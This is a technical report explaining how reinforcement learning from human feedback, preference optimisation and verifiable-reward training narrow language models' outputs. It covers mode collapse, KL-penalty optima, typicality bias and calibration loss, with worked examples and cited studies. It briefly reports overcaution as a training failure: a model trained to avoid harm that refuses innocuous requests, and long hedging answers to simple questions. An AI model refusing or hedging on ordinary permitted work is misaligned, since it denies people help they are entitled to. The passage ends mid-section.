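# How reinforcement learning and preference tuning narrow language models toward their training prompts and response styles

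## Background: training a language model against a reward

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes all later training. They show it example answers, then score answers and adjust the network to make high-scoring ones more likely. Training against a score has made chatbots far more useful, but it can also make their output much less varied than before. For example, a model may return to the same few jokes or write in one style whatever the subject.

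Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe a language model as a conditional probability distribution. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiply those probabilities along a response and the product is the probability of the whole response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and π is the model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. Each time a user asks for a joke, the software draws a response at random from this distribution. If one pun has a probability of 0.4, about four users in ten will get that pun. Post-training changes a model's variety only by moving probability from some responses to others.

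### A request for a joke, stage by stage

Pretraining produces the **base model**, which is a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a sample in which a strong base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly names George W. Bush, then goes on to unrelated text about an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Given "Tell me a joke", such a model might produce a joke, but it might just as well produce a second request or a forum reply, because all of these follow that sentence somewhere on the web.

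**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Contractors wrote good responses, and the SFT dataset held about 13,000 prompts. For the joke request, a contractor would write a joke, and training would raise the probability of each token in that joke.

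SFT alone can narrow a model, even though it involves no reward. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned the base model Mistral-12B on a public set of instructions and answers, then asked it for a funny joke ten times. Four of the ten were versions of one pun about a chicken at a séance, and three were the joke about scientists not trusting atoms. Ten samples only illustrate the effect, but the paper's larger tests also found it. When they tuned the same model on a different dataset, the overlap between its responses to short instructions rose from 12.7 to 45.1 on a 100-point scale, while the quality score from an AI judge stayed at 3.8 out of 5.

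Example answers only go so far, and nobody can write down a formula for "funny" (humour is Chaudhari and colleagues' own example of a goal that resists specification). People can, however, say which of two jokes they like better. A prompt with a preferred and a rejected response is a preference pair, and a **reward model** is a model that learns from many such comparisons to give each response a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

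P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A joke that scores one point above another should win about 73% of comparisons between the two. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on contractors' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. The language model writes some jokes, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring jokes more likely and lower-scoring jokes less likely. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 prompts, all from users of OpenAI's programming interface. The prompts came without human-written answers, since from this stage on the model learns from its own output.

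Without some restraint the process tends to go wrong. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that models often drift into nonsense when nothing holds them near their starting point. So developers keep a frozen copy of the model from which reinforcement learning starts, the **reference model**, and charge the model for moving away from it. Training then maximizes the average, over prompts and sampled responses, of

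r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the **KL penalty** its name. The weight β sets its strength, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Suppose the reference model gave a certain pun a probability of 1% and the tuned model gives it 50%. The natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9, so with β at 0.1 each telling costs 0.39 points of reward. A pun that outscores its rivals by several points can easily absorb that. (The exact balance between score and penalty has a formula, which accounts for a good deal of the concentration.)

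**Direct preference optimization (DPO)**, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), tunes a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the preferred joke and the rejected one, measuring each against the reference model. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, points out that DPO needs less computation than RLHF because it generates no new answers during training. For the same reason, DPO doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of a joke outside the pairs.

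The newest stage is **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, named in *Tulu 3* (2024). A program checks whether the answer is right and assigns the reward. Türkoğlu's example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers skipped SFT and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The KL penalty is optional in RLVR. The 32-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) went through RLVR with β set to 0.1, but the next generation, Olmo 3, had no KL penalty in its RLVR stage (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026).

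No program can check whether a joke is funny, so RLVR would normally leave out the joke request. Training on the algebra may still change the model's jokes, because the same weights produce both.

In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten wordings and starting a new conversation each time (*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*). Over 90% of the 1,008 jokes they collected were the same 25, and four puns (about a scarecrow, a tomato, a maths book and atoms) made up about half. They had no base model to compare with, so their count does not show which training stage caused the narrowing. Some of the repetition may come from the pretraining text, since all 25 jokes were already online. Jokes from standard prompting in *Persona Generators* (2026) still cluster around a few subjects, including skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership.

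### Why it matters that the scorer stays fixed

Tuning changes only the language model being trained. The reward model and the reference model stay fixed, an assumption that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states explicitly in its account of the objective. Keeping them fixed has a large effect on the variety of the trained model's responses.

Suppose the reward model scores the scarecrow pun 0.3 points above other jokes that people would find just as funny, perhaps because a few contractors happened to like it. The first round of training makes the pun slightly more likely, so the model produces it more often in the next round, and it gets the same 0.3-point advantage each time. A human audience would tire of the pun, but a standard reward model scores each response without any record of what other users heard, so repetition doesn't lower the pun's score.

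Developers can update the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the latest model and training a new reward model on them, although most of their comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models. Casper and colleagues see a problem with updating too, because features that the reward model overrates become more common in the responses people compare, while features it underrates disappear. Once the language model stops producing alternatives, people's feedback can do little to correct it.

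The checker in RLVR has fewer stylistic biases. But it typically gives every correct answer the same reward, so the reward doesn't prevent training from eliminating unusual correct methods.

### Two kinds of narrowing and three training distributions

In the joke experiments, responses to the same prompt became more alike. The extreme form of this is mode collapse, in which a model puts most of its probability on a few responses even though many would be acceptable.

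Another kind of narrowing is visible only when comparing responses to different prompts. Styles and behaviours that a model learned on its training prompts can dominate its responses to prompts where nobody rewarded them. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that learns to avoid harm and then refuses innocuous requests. As a milder example, Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's mistakes.

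Developers often want the effects of training to carry over to prompts unlike those in the training data, but this may not happen. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such prompts were very rare in its tuning data. It wrote fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but Türkoğlu notes that this advantage disappeared without that request.

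Either of these two kinds of narrowing can occur without the other. For example, one model could write many different jokes in the same cheerful tone, while another could repeat a single joke but still write varied letters.

People often describe both as a pull toward the "training distribution", a phrase with at least three meanings:

- the pretraining text, which for Olmo 3 runs to about 6 trillion tokens;
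- the prompts that developers use in tuning, of which the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model had about 105,000;
- the responses that tuning rewarded, which in reinforcement learning do not exist in advance, because the model produces them as it goes.

The difference matters because a model that moves toward the rewarded responses usually moves away from the breadth of the pretraining text. This report is mainly about the tuning prompts and the rewarded responses. Pretraining text is relevant mostly as the source of the variety that a model can lose during tuning.

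### Narrowing as the purpose of tuning

Some of that variety is worth removing, such as Llama's digression into gambling law when asked about a president. Training should make wrong, rude and incoherent responses rare, and any method that does so will concentrate probability on the remaining responses.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2023 that mode collapse can help or harm, depending on the case. In their example, an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times in ten and "no" on the tenth. Other preferences, such as gender balance, concern the distribution of responses, so no single response can satisfy them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explicitly compares the spread of a model's responses with that of a set of example responses. By this measure, a model can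 be too varied or too uniform, and further fine-tuning can correct either problem.

In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that mode collapse "might even be a desirable property from a safety perspective". They were considering asking a model to predict what human researchers would write. A base model spreads its probability widely enough to say things no human would say, which could be a serious fault in a predictor of humans. They also saw mode collapse as a warning sign. In the idealized theory they used, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should not produce mode collapse, so its appearance hinted at other, possibly worse, departures from that theory.

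Both statements predate the term RLVR, and neither included a measurement of how much of the narrowing is useful. Karouzos and colleagues later measured this on Olmo 3, whose developers release a checkpoint after every training stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and compared the loss of diversity among all responses with the loss among correct responses only. If tuning only removed errors, the correct responses would stay as varied as before. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss was narrowing among correct answers. The share was 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about format. The claim that tuning only removes mistakes is therefore nearly true for HumanEval, but not for mathematics or IFEval.

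The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in creative writing, which has no correct answers. An AI judge preferred the fully tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Over the same training, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

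## How the training objective concentrates probability

Training rarely reaches the exact maximum of the RLHF objective (reward minus the KL penalty), but a short calculation shows where that maximum lies. Much of the narrowing is present at that maximum, even without flaws in the data or the algorithm.

### The model that maximizes the objective

For a prompt x, training maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

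where E is the average over responses y drawn from the model π. The KL term is an average over the same responses, so the two terms combine into one:

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β ]

The last two terms in the bracket are, apart from their sign, the logarithm of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That product is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all possible responses don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), fixes this:

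π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) doesn't depend on the model being trained, so training can change only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π equals π\*. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, showed that it has the same optimum.

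In words, the ideal tuned model takes each response's probability in the reference model, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescales. When we compare two responses, Z(x) cancels:

π\*(A | x) / π\*(B | x) = [π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x)] · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

The reward gap is divided by β inside an exponential, so halving β squares the gap's effect. If the reference model tells the scarecrow pun 1% of the time and every other joke earns 0.3 points less, a β of 0.1 multiplies the pun's odds by e³, or about 20, and raises its share to 17%. A β of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 400 and raises the share to 80%.

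GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two responses are equally likely in the reference model but differ by 0.1 in reward, the higher-reward response ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting.

A value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A β of 0.001 in one system may therefore concentrate probability no more than a β of 0.1 in another.

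### From a 60/40 preference to a 98/2 model

Preference data supply a natural scale. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a gap between two scores into a chance of winning the comparison. Solving it for the gap gives

r_A − r_B = ln [ p / (1 − p) ]

where p is the share of comparisons that A wins. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. An accurate reward model will learn this gap.

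If the reference model produces A and B equally often, the ratio of their probabilities after tuning is exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1 the ratio is 1.5, so the model splits 60/40, as the annotators did. With β = 0.1 the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model produces A about 98% of the time.

The same calculation for other splits gives these probabilities for A:

| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
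|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) generalize the result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. With two possible responses, the tuned model's probability for one of them is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer it. The paper reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1 for RLHF and DPO, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100.

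Their motivating example is a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imagined survey, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the minimum wage a probability above 99.99%, even though the survey responses were recorded correctly and the reward model is accurate.

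Whether this sharpening is a fault depends on why people disagreed. If 60% of annotators pick the correct answer and 40% slip up, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is an improvement on the annotators. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset for one of their experiments, that much of this was probably random error, and that sharpening works like a majority vote on errors. But a 60/40 split over jokes or tax policy produces the same reward gap as a 60/40 split caused by carelessness, so the objective sharpens both in the same way.

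Real models may also fall short of the optimum, because developers often stop training early. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) accept that early stopping reduces the distortion, but they argue that it can't eliminate it because training still moves the model toward a distorted optimum.

### Why rare good answers stay rare

RLVR usually gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, so there is no reward gap between two correct answers. The exponential then equals 1, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this result does not depend on β, so weakening the penalty does not make the rarer answer more likely relative to the more common one.

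A reference model might solve a maths problem by a common method 30% of the time and by an unusual method 2% of the time, and get it wrong the other 68%. At β = 0.1, the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one rises by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Wrong answers become very rare, the common method rises to about 94% and the unusual one to about 6%. The unusual method is three times as likely as before, but the common method is still 15 times as likely as the unusual one.

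When RLVR rewards all correct answers equally, its optimum removes wrong answers and preserves the relative probabilities of correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues measured Olmo 3 and found that more than half the diversity lost in mathematics was narrowing among correct answers. The RLVR optimum can't explain that narrowing, but earlier training stages might, as might learning from a limited number of samples.

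An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports this. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. The formula explains why 1 remained more likely than 2, and why changing β didn't help. It would explain a complete collapse only if the model was already almost certain to say 1, so sampling effects during training probably caused the rest of the collapse.

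A rare answer can overtake a common one only by earning more reward, and then β decides the winner. Setting the two probabilities equal in the ratio formula gives the crossover:

β = (r_rare − r_common) / (log π_ref(common) − log π_ref(rare))

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the common response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, compared with 1.0 and about 0.26% for the rare one. The formula predicts that the two responses are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. Consistent with this, the common response was more likely after training at β = 0.15, and the rare one at β = 0.10. Developers who lower β to get more variety may therefore only change which response dominates.

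### Preference collapse

The examples with annotators assumed that the reference model gave A and B equal probability. Real reference models give some responses much higher probability than others, and Xiao and colleagues show that this distorts the outcome even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

Suppose the reference model produces B 99 times as often as A, while 60% of people prefer A. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds of A over B are the reference odds (1 to 99) multiplied by the annotators' odds (60 to 40), so A appears only about 1.5% of the time even though most people prefer it. Lowering β to 0.1 raises A's share to 37%, and at 0.01 it is nearly 100%. A β of about 0.081 would reproduce the 60/40 split for this pair, but a pair with different reference odds would need a different β, and a training run uses the same β for every pair.

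Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model is so lopsided that the tuned model virtually disregards one side's preference. To see how often this might arise, they drew two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. In most pairs, the reference model put nearly all the weight on one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

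These lopsided pairs are weaker evidence about opinions than they look. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one. Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a cause of the imbalance. Many different strings can also express the same opinion, so a model could give any particular long defence of A a tiny probability and still defend A quite often.

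### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

A standard reply to these arguments is that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof of this. If the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimal model, because it multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive. The paper concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

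The mathematics is right, but the conclusion concerns only whether a probability is exactly zero. Users see sampled responses, and a response with a nonzero probability may almost never appear. When annotators split 60/40 and β is 0.1, someone who asks ten times has a 16% chance of seeing response B at least once. If the model chose B 40% of the time, as the annotators did, the chance would be over 99%. With the same β and an 80/20 split, B appears about once in a million responses. At β = 0.01, even the 60/40 split gives B a probability of about one in 4 × 10¹⁷.

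GX-Chen and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which a model passes only if it gives high probability to all high-reward responses. At common settings, even a model trained with perfect optimization and unlimited computing power would often fail it.

This also weakens Hubinger and colleagues' reading of mode collapse as a warning sign. Mode collapse could reflect a departure from the KL-regularized ideal, as the experiment with 1 and 2 suggests, but the ideal itself may also be heavily concentrated when β is small.

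### Forward and reverse KL

Some researchers put the blame on the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two ways to measure the distance between a tuned model and its reference model:

- **Reverse KL**, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's responses. RLHF normally uses this one.
- **Forward KL**, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses.

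Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between A and B, and the tuned model gives B a probability of zero. The reverse KL is ln 2, or about 0.69, a moderate penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. The forward KL is infinite because the reference model still produces B.

Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering". The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both.

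GX-Chen and colleagues object that this picture depends on the bell curve being too simple to match its target. A flexible model, such as a large neural network, can match a two-peaked target from either direction. What counts is the shape of the target itself, and a forward KL penalty defines a different target from a reverse one:

π\*(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

Here Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. As β shrinks, Λ falls towards the highest reward, the denominator for the best response approaches zero, and that response gets most of the probability. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that how many good responses remain likely depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and much less on the direction of the penalty.

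Putting the 60/40 example through both formulas, with equal reference probabilities, suggests that the direction matters more than that:

| β | Reverse KL: share of A and B | Forward KL: share of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 0.1 | 98 / 2 | 89 / 11 |
| 0.01 | almost 100 / 0 | 99 / 1 |

Probability becomes concentrated in both columns, as GX-Chen and colleagues say. But at β = 0.01, the model trained with forward KL still produces B about once in 80 responses, often enough that a user could notice. As β falls, B's probability shrinks exponentially with reverse KL but only in proportion to β with forward KL.

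Other researchers think the direction of the KL penalty matters more. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the field has focused on reverse KL and so neglected a powerful way to keep reasoning models diverse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of diverse solutions to reverse KL and proposes approximating forward KL instead. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), however, argues that neither penalty works in RLVR, because reverse KL leads to the exponential formula derived above and forward KL fails when rewards are excessive.

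This disagreement is partly about different procedures. *Beyond Mode Collapse* first constructs a target that spreads probability over a group of sampled answers, then moves the model towards it. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that a different procedure, maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty, does not in general follow a forward KL gradient towards any fixed target. Their main advice is to start by building a diverse target, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* does.

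### Matching the annotators' preferences

If the optimum is the problem, one solution is to write an objective with a better optimum. Xiao and colleagues looked for one whose solution reproduces the preferences in the reward model, so that a 60/40 split among annotators remains 60/40 in the model. They treated the penalty as an unknown function of the response's probability, derived a differential equation that it must satisfy, and solved it. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the only solution is to maximize the average of

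r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

The average of −log π is the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The reference model has disappeared from the formula, and the optimum is simply

π\*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching.

In practice, the plain version of preference matching produced unnatural text. With OPT-1.3B, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step) was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The likely reason is that almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish, and a reward model trained on real responses scores gibberish unreliably. Without a reference model, nothing else rules it out.

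Their working version uses the reference model again, as a filter. The new entropy term applies to responses whose reference probability is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty applies to those below it. They measured the divergence between each tuned model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses and the reward model's preferences, where zero would be a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The gain for Llama depended on how the reward was scaled, and in the setting that corresponds to β = 0.1, the divergence fell only from 1.53 to 1.33.

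Output can become less diverse even as a model comes to agree more closely with the reward model. In the run that produced Llama's 1.57, measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average response more than doubled in length. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the filter concentrates the model on responses above the threshold. The method may therefore suit a developer who wants opinions in the right proportions better than one who wants more varied stories.

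### Separate weights for variety and for the reference model

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it. The second account is more accurate on this point. Xiao and colleagues show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, even when people prefer it by only 51 to 49.

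Slocum and colleagues do identify a real defect in the penalty, though. It does two jobs with one weight, as splitting it shows:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The entropy H(π) rewards variety. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), the average of −log π_ref over the model's responses, penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference model. A developer who raises β to get more variety also pushes the model more strongly toward responses that are likely under the reference model.

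Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α. The optimum becomes

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

Setting α equal to β recovers ordinary RLHF. Raising α to 0.2 while keeping β at 0.1 turns a 60/40 preference into 88/12 instead of 98/2. It also weakens the reference model's effect, so the ratio between the two correct methods in the maths example falls from 15 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which no value of β could achieve in ordinary RLHF. At α = 1, training does not sharpen the annotators' preferences.

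The ratio α/β works like a temperature. Sampling temperature flattens the probabilities of each next token separately, so high settings soon produce out-of-place words, and one bad token can ruin the rest of the response. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole responses and keeps their order, so the best response remains the most likely. In Slocum and colleagues' illustration, DPO's two-sentence stories about a doctor repeatedly feature a Dr. Amelia. Raising the token temperature to 1.4 produced other names but also a lot of gibberish, while Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 varied the stories and kept them much more coherent.

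In a broader test, they tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning beat DPO sampled at a higher token temperature in all nine combinations. In six, it also beat DPO sampled with rules that exclude unlikely tokens.

The mathematics tests show the downside of variety. The table gives the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct (pass@k) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. "Hard" problems are those that took a comparison model more than 64 attempts to solve.

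| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Medium, 1 attempt | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |

Variety helps when a problem is hard and the model gets many attempts. The concentrated model is clearly better for someone who wants one answer to an easy question. The advantage of variety on hard problems also shrinks against a stronger baseline. When both methods used a sampling rule that drops unlikely tokens, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the harder MATH dataset.

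Quality fell as α approached 1, the setting that reproduces human preferences, and Slocum and colleagues recommend an intermediate value. Noise in the preference data may be the reason, since matching the annotators exactly means matching their mistakes too.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts from a threshold τ above which a response counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor, z. Every good response then receives the reward

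r̄(y) = r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. The bonus is largest for responses that the reference model rarely produces, and it exactly offsets their lower probability under that model. In the maths example, the common method is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The unusual method is 15 times rarer, so with β at 0.1 its reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln 15, or about 1.27. With these rewards, the two methods are equally likely under the formula for the optimum.

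On the task with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA learned to give both answers almost equally often while still earning nearly full reward. For open-ended questions, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and counted how many functionally different responses it gave. The base model averaged 4.01, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. MARA reached 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward version's gain is distinguishable from noise. Both versions also scored higher than the standard algorithms on a second reward model not used in training.

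A different measure, based on the meaning of the responses, did not improve. It was 0.220 for the base model, 0.192 to 0.193 for the standard algorithms and 0.186 to 0.193 for MARA. This may be partly because the formula equalizes individual strings, so ten wordings of the same idea count as ten good responses and a different idea expressed once counts as only one. The results in drug discovery were similar. MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569 in one task), but they were no more varied in structure.

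The threshold makes every response above τ equally desirable. This suits a maths problem with a right answer, but for jokes, someone has to decide how much worse than the best a joke can be and still receive the same probability.

### Loss of calibration

Concentration also affects a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that post-training made its calibration considerably worse.

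The formula for the optimum leads us to expect overconfidence. Take a large group of two-option questions on which the reference model assigns 60% probability to its first choice, and that choice is correct 60% of the time. If training rewards correct answers with 1 and wrong answers with 0, the first choice earns 0.6 on average and the alternative 0.4. The model can't distinguish the questions it gets wrong from the rest, so training shifts its probabilities according to these averages. At β = 0.1, the 0.2 difference multiplies the original odds of 1.5 by e², giving odds of about 11 to 1, so the model now assigns 92% probability to a choice that is correct 60% of the time.

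Pretraining and SFT don't create this pressure, because their loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base model Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 21 percentage points for GPT-4o and 25 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned with SFT and DPO. The paper's correction method, which uses a pretrained model to estimate how confident the tuned one should be, reduced those gaps to about 7 and 5 points, so much of the miscalibration can be corrected without retraining.

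Slocum and colleagues tested whether changing the objective would prevent the problem. They gave their Mistral-7B models multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and measured the probabilities of the four answer letters. The DPO model was less well calibrated than the supervised model it started from. Raising α/β during training quickly reversed this loss of calibration, and some models were better calibrated than the supervised model. Models trained with α/β slightly above 1 were also more accurate than the DPO model.

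## How preference data and reward models favour familiar responses

At the optimum of the RLHF objective, two responses with equal rewards have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. This protects variety only if equally good responses get equal rewards. In practice, rewards also depend on how long, confident or conventional a response is, and training amplifies those differences just as it amplifies differences in quality.

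### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators favour familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative. They attribute this "typicality bias" to well-known psychological tendencies, such as liking things more after repeated exposure and judging text that is easy to process as truer and better.

As a stand-in for familiarity, the paper uses the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to a response, since such a model has learned what people usually write. The reward then has two parts, apart from a noise term that cancels out:

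r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the weight that annotators give to familiarity. (This α is unrelated to the entropy weight in Soft Preference Learning.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β + (α/β) · log π_ref(y | x))

The exponential of (α/β) · log π_ref is π_ref raised to the power α/β, so the reference probability appears twice. Combining the two gives

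π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If α is zero, this is the ordinary RLHF optimum. If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and training makes likely responses more likely, even when they are no better than the rest.

In an invented example, two replies to a request for a birthday message are equally good, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. The odds rise from 7:3 to about 161:1, so the tuned model gives the replies probabilities of about 99.4% and 0.6%. Without typicality bias, they would have stayed at 70% and 30%.

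A mild preference among annotators is enough to produce this result. The familiar message scores about 0.42 points higher (0.5 × ln(7/3)), which corresponds to annotators preferring it in 60% of comparisons. A larger β weakens the effect (at β = 1 the split is 78 to 22), but no value of β removes it.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias toward familiar responses, because the bias is in the preferences themselves. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker that rewards only correct answers has no term that favours familiarity.

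### Estimating the strength of the bias

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt, matched on correctness rating. They then tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating.

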